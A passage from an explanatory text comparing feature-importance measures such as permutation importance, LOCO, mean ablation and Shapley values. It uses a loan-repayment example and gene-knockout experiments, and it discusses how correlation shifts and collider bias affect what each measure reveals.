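A model can be accurate for years and then fail because two features that used to move together no longer do. The running example shows what each measure would have revealed beforehand. Suppose income (X1) remains the only cause of repayment and each feature keeps its own distribution, but the correlation between income and home value changes to ρ. Model A's error stays the same. Model B's error exceeds it by

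$$E\left[\left(\frac{X_1 - X_2}{2}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1-\rho}{2},$$

which is 0.05 at the original correlation of 0.9 and 0.50 at zero. The rise of 0.45 is exactly the permutation importance of X2 in Model B, because shuffling home values removes their relation to income.

LOCO and conditional permutation importance would give the developer no warning, because both describe the population under the old correlation.

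Permutation importance answers this question only if the analyst shuffles the right feature. X1 scores 2 in Model A, though the break would not affect A. Shuffling X1 separates it from the outcome as well as from X2, so it simulates a different failure, in which the income records become meaningless. Shuffling also underestimates the damage if the correlation reverses, as at ρ = −0.9, where Model B's excess error is 0.95.

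Ablation to the mean simulates another failure, in which the supplier of home values stops sending data and the bank's software fills in the average. Model B's error then rises by 0.20. The best test is the one that most resembles the failure the developer expects.

A feature can be risky to drop even when its LOCO score is small. Suppose income data are expensive and the bank considers doing without them. The LOCO score of income is only 0.19, which is correct for the data on which the bank computed it. If the correlation later falls to zero, Model A will survive the change, but the error of the retrained model, which predicts 0.9x2, will exceed Model A's by 1.81. The error from predicting the average for everyone would exceed Model A's by only 1.

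All these figures hold only if the relation between income and repayment stays the same. In a recession that relation may change too, and then shuffling old data can't show how well the model will perform. The developer would then need data from the new conditions, or a simulation of them that experts find credible.

### What drives the outcome in the population?

Someone who asks what drives an outcome may want to know what helps to predict it or what would change it. For prediction, LOCO or an error-based Shapley value is suitable, depending on whether correlated features should share the credit. These scores can at best suggest which possible causes to test. In the gene example, Chen and colleagues want credit to spread over correlated genes because the ranking is a list of candidates for further experiments. Testing a false candidate wastes some laboratory time, but a cause missing from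 the list may never be tested.

Experiments settle more, but the analyst still has to define the question. Raskutti and colleagues discuss studies in which biologists switch off one gene at a time and record the activity of the others. Models trained on these data predict how cells will respond. Switching off any gene disturbs a cell, so a model can look successful by predicting the same general disturbance every time, even if it has learned nothing about particular genes. Comparing its predictions with untreated cells would not expose this failure. A stricter baseline is the best single prediction for all cells. If a model can't beat that baseline, there is no evidence that it has learned what individual genes do.

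An effect can also be total or direct. Switching off gene G may change gene J only because it changes a third gene, M, which acts on J. Raskutti and colleagues consider the direct effect more relevant to choosing drug targets, and define it by comparing cells in which every gene other than J has the same activity. If the experimenter chose at random which gene to switch off in each cell, there was no confounding to begin with, and this comparison can introduce some, although Raskutti and colleagues say it removes the possibility. Suppose an unrecorded factor, such as the cell's stage of growth, affects both M and J. M is then a collider, like the glucose reading in the diabetes test. Among cells with the same level of M, those without G tend to differ from the rest in stage of growth, so J can appear to respond directly to G when it doesn't.

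A drug developer may not need the direct effect. If switching off G reliably lowers J through M, a drug that blocks G will lower J too. The direct effect matters more if the drug has to work in patients whose M doesn't respond to G, or if changing M would cause harm.
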